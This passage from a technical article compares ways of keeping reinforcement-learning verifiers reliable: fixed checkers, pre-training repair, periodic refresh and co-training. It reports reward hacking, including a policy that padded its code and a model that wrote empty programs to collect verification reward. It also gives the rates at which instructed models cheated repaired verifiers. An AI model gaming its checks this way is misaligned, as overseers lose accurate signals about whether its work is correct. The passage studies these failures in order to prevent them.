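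Two other experiments in *The Verification Horizon* suggest that a better fixed verifier can help considerably. In one, the team removed training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. This single round of cleaning improved the trained policy on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same.

In the other, a policy learned to build web pages. When the judge looked at code or screenshots, the policy earned more reward by writing ever longer code. A different judge operated each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and scored what happened. With that judge, the policy's code stayed about the same length and its test scores were higher. The improvement came from checking something closer to the real goal, and the team doesn't attribute it to updating the judge during training.

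### How co-training can collapse

A verifier that learns during the run can also learn to give useless verdicts. Early in training with *RL Tango*, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon began to label every solution incorrect. If 90% of solutions are wrong, these labels are right 90% of the time, but they give the policy no information. To counter this, *RL Tango* gives the rarer class more weight, in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, a verdict on a right solution counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one.

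Singh and colleagues describe two other failures. In the first, the verifier gives every program a middling score. They originally rewarded a score v with 1 − |v − y|, where y is 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 0.5 always earns half the maximum reward, and when the verifier can't distinguish right programs from wrong ones, no other score earns more on average. They solved this by giving no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of y.

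The second failure comes from using one model both to write programs and to verify them. If the model also earns reward for recognizing wrong programs, it can write empty ones, which fail the tests but are easy to score as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. An empty program can still appear in such a pair, but the model has to keep writing correct programs to earn any verification reward.

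Tests exposed all three problems or made them easy to fix, because they showed which solutions were correct. The danger is greater when the model produces its own labels. Suppose the reward goes to whichever answer is most common among a policy's attempts. On one question, the policy gives the right answer 45% of the time and no other answer more than 20% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Training would push accuracy towards 100% on the first question and towards zero on the second, and the reward would approach its maximum on both.

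Whether such training helps on average depends on how often the policy's most common answer was right before training. It can't correct the policy when that answer is wrong, and updating a verifier with the same labels would make the mistake harder to remove. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) examines this limit and reports that self-generated rewards drift away from correctness without an outside source of truth. Zhou's frozen-judge experiments, described earlier, show how far a pass rate can rise without any gain in accuracy. If that judge had been retrained on its own verdicts, the new data would have contained no evidence against them.

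### Repaired verifiers still have weaknesses

Developers can also update a verifier without training any policy, by having another model attack it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues did this for tasks that agents carry out on a computer in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). One language model looks for ways to pass the verifier without doing the task, and another repairs the weaknesses that the first one finds. Before accepting a repair, the system checks that known correct solutions still pass and that a model can still solve the task honestly. The next attack targets the repaired verifier.

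They tested the result with stronger models than the ones that had made the repairs, and told these models to cheat. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The single repair, which used up to 15 successful attacks, went through the same checks as the repeated repairs.

| Share of attempts | Original verifiers | After a single repair | After repeated repairs |
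|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating, verifier's code hidden | 69.9% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Successful cheating, verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 93.8% | 91.2% |

Repairing the verifier repeatedly worked better than repairing it once, because each repair can leave other weaknesses or change which attacks work. This supports updating a verifier against new attacks. But all the repairs came before the tests with stronger models, so a developer could make them in advance and keep the verifier fixed during training.

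The repaired verifiers still had many weaknesses. Opus 5 cheated successfully in nearly two-thirds of its attempts when it could read the code. These figures come from models instructed to cheat, so they don't predict how often a policy would find the same weaknesses in training. But a policy gets far more attempts, and each success makes the next one more likely.

Repairing a verifier can also make it reject more honest solutions. When Zeng and colleagues made a single repair without checking it against honest solutions, the verifier blocked more attacks, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 83.0%. A developer who measured only the errors the verifier still accepted would have preferred this version.

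### What updating costs and when it is worth it

The main cost of a refresh is finding mistakes to learn from. In the earlier example with three types of programming mistake, training ended with 11.1% of accepted programs wrong. An audit of 1,000 accepted programs would find about 111 mistakes. Suppose that retraining the verifier on them lets it catch half of the remaining mistakes, and that the policy trains until everything passes again. If training acts as a filter, the wrong share falls to

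(0.111 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.111 × 0.5) = 5.9%

In the next audit of 1,000 programs, auditors find only 59 mistakes. If the verifier again learns to catch half, the wrong share falls to 3.0% and a third audit finds 30. Each round costs almost twice as much per mistake found as the one before, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder for auditors to recognize. If the policy also discovers new mistakes between rounds, the benefit shrinks further. Eventually, the money is better spent on a different kind of check.

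Co-training avoids most of the labelling work when a checker can supply the labels, but it adds computation to every step. Memory can also run short, because the usual method for training on human feedback already keeps four models in memory, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out, and a verifier that is being trained needs more memory than a frozen one. Using a single model as both policy and verifier saves memory, but it makes failures like the empty-program loop possible.

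Updating the verifier also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the pass rate falls from 90% to 80% after an update, the policy may have got worse or the verifier may have become stricter. Scoring the same saved outputs with both versions of the verifier helps distinguish these explanations, and a hidden check that stays the same shows whether the policy is improving. A verifier that trains only on recent outputs may also forget older mistakes, so developers should keep examples of them in its training data.

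| Choice | Main cost | Where the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed checker | Rejects some correct outputs | Tasks with reliable reference answers and a low miss rate |
| Repair the verifier before training | Searching for weaknesses, and checking that correct outputs still pass | Test suites and agent tasks with known or easily found weaknesses |
| Refresh the verifier between rounds | New trusted labels in every round | Tasks without a reliable checker, when a hidden check shows accepted errors growing |
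| Co-train the verifier | More computation at every step, and a risk of collapse | Learned reward models used alongside an automatic source of correct labels |

For mathematics problems with known answers, the evidence favours a precise fixed checker. Hong and colleagues gained only half a point by replacing theirs with an updated reward model, and a developer might gain as much by fixing the checker's false rejections. Accepted errors did not increase in Zhang's runs with weak tests, so those results also give little reason to keep updating a test suite during short runs. Strengthening the tests before training would remove many of those errors at once.

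Frozen learned reward models are much riskier. They failed in both of Hong and colleagues' experiments and in Choudhury's text game. Some hold up, as xVerify did in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so a developer can start with a frozen model and watch the score on the hidden check. If that score stops rising while the reward continues to climb, the safest response is to stop the run, return to an earlier version of the policy and update the reward model before continuing.

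The rising miss rates in Wang's experiments make it hard to justify keeping a judge fixed over a long training run if it has no reference answers. Instead of retraining the judge, one can have it write its own answer first or add a trusted verifier at frequent intervals, either of which can remove much of the incentive to exploit it. If neither is possible, the judge needs new labels from people or another source that doesn't miss the same mistakes. Updating the judge on its own verdicts avoids the need for new labels, but the mistakes it misses will stay in the training data labeled as correct.
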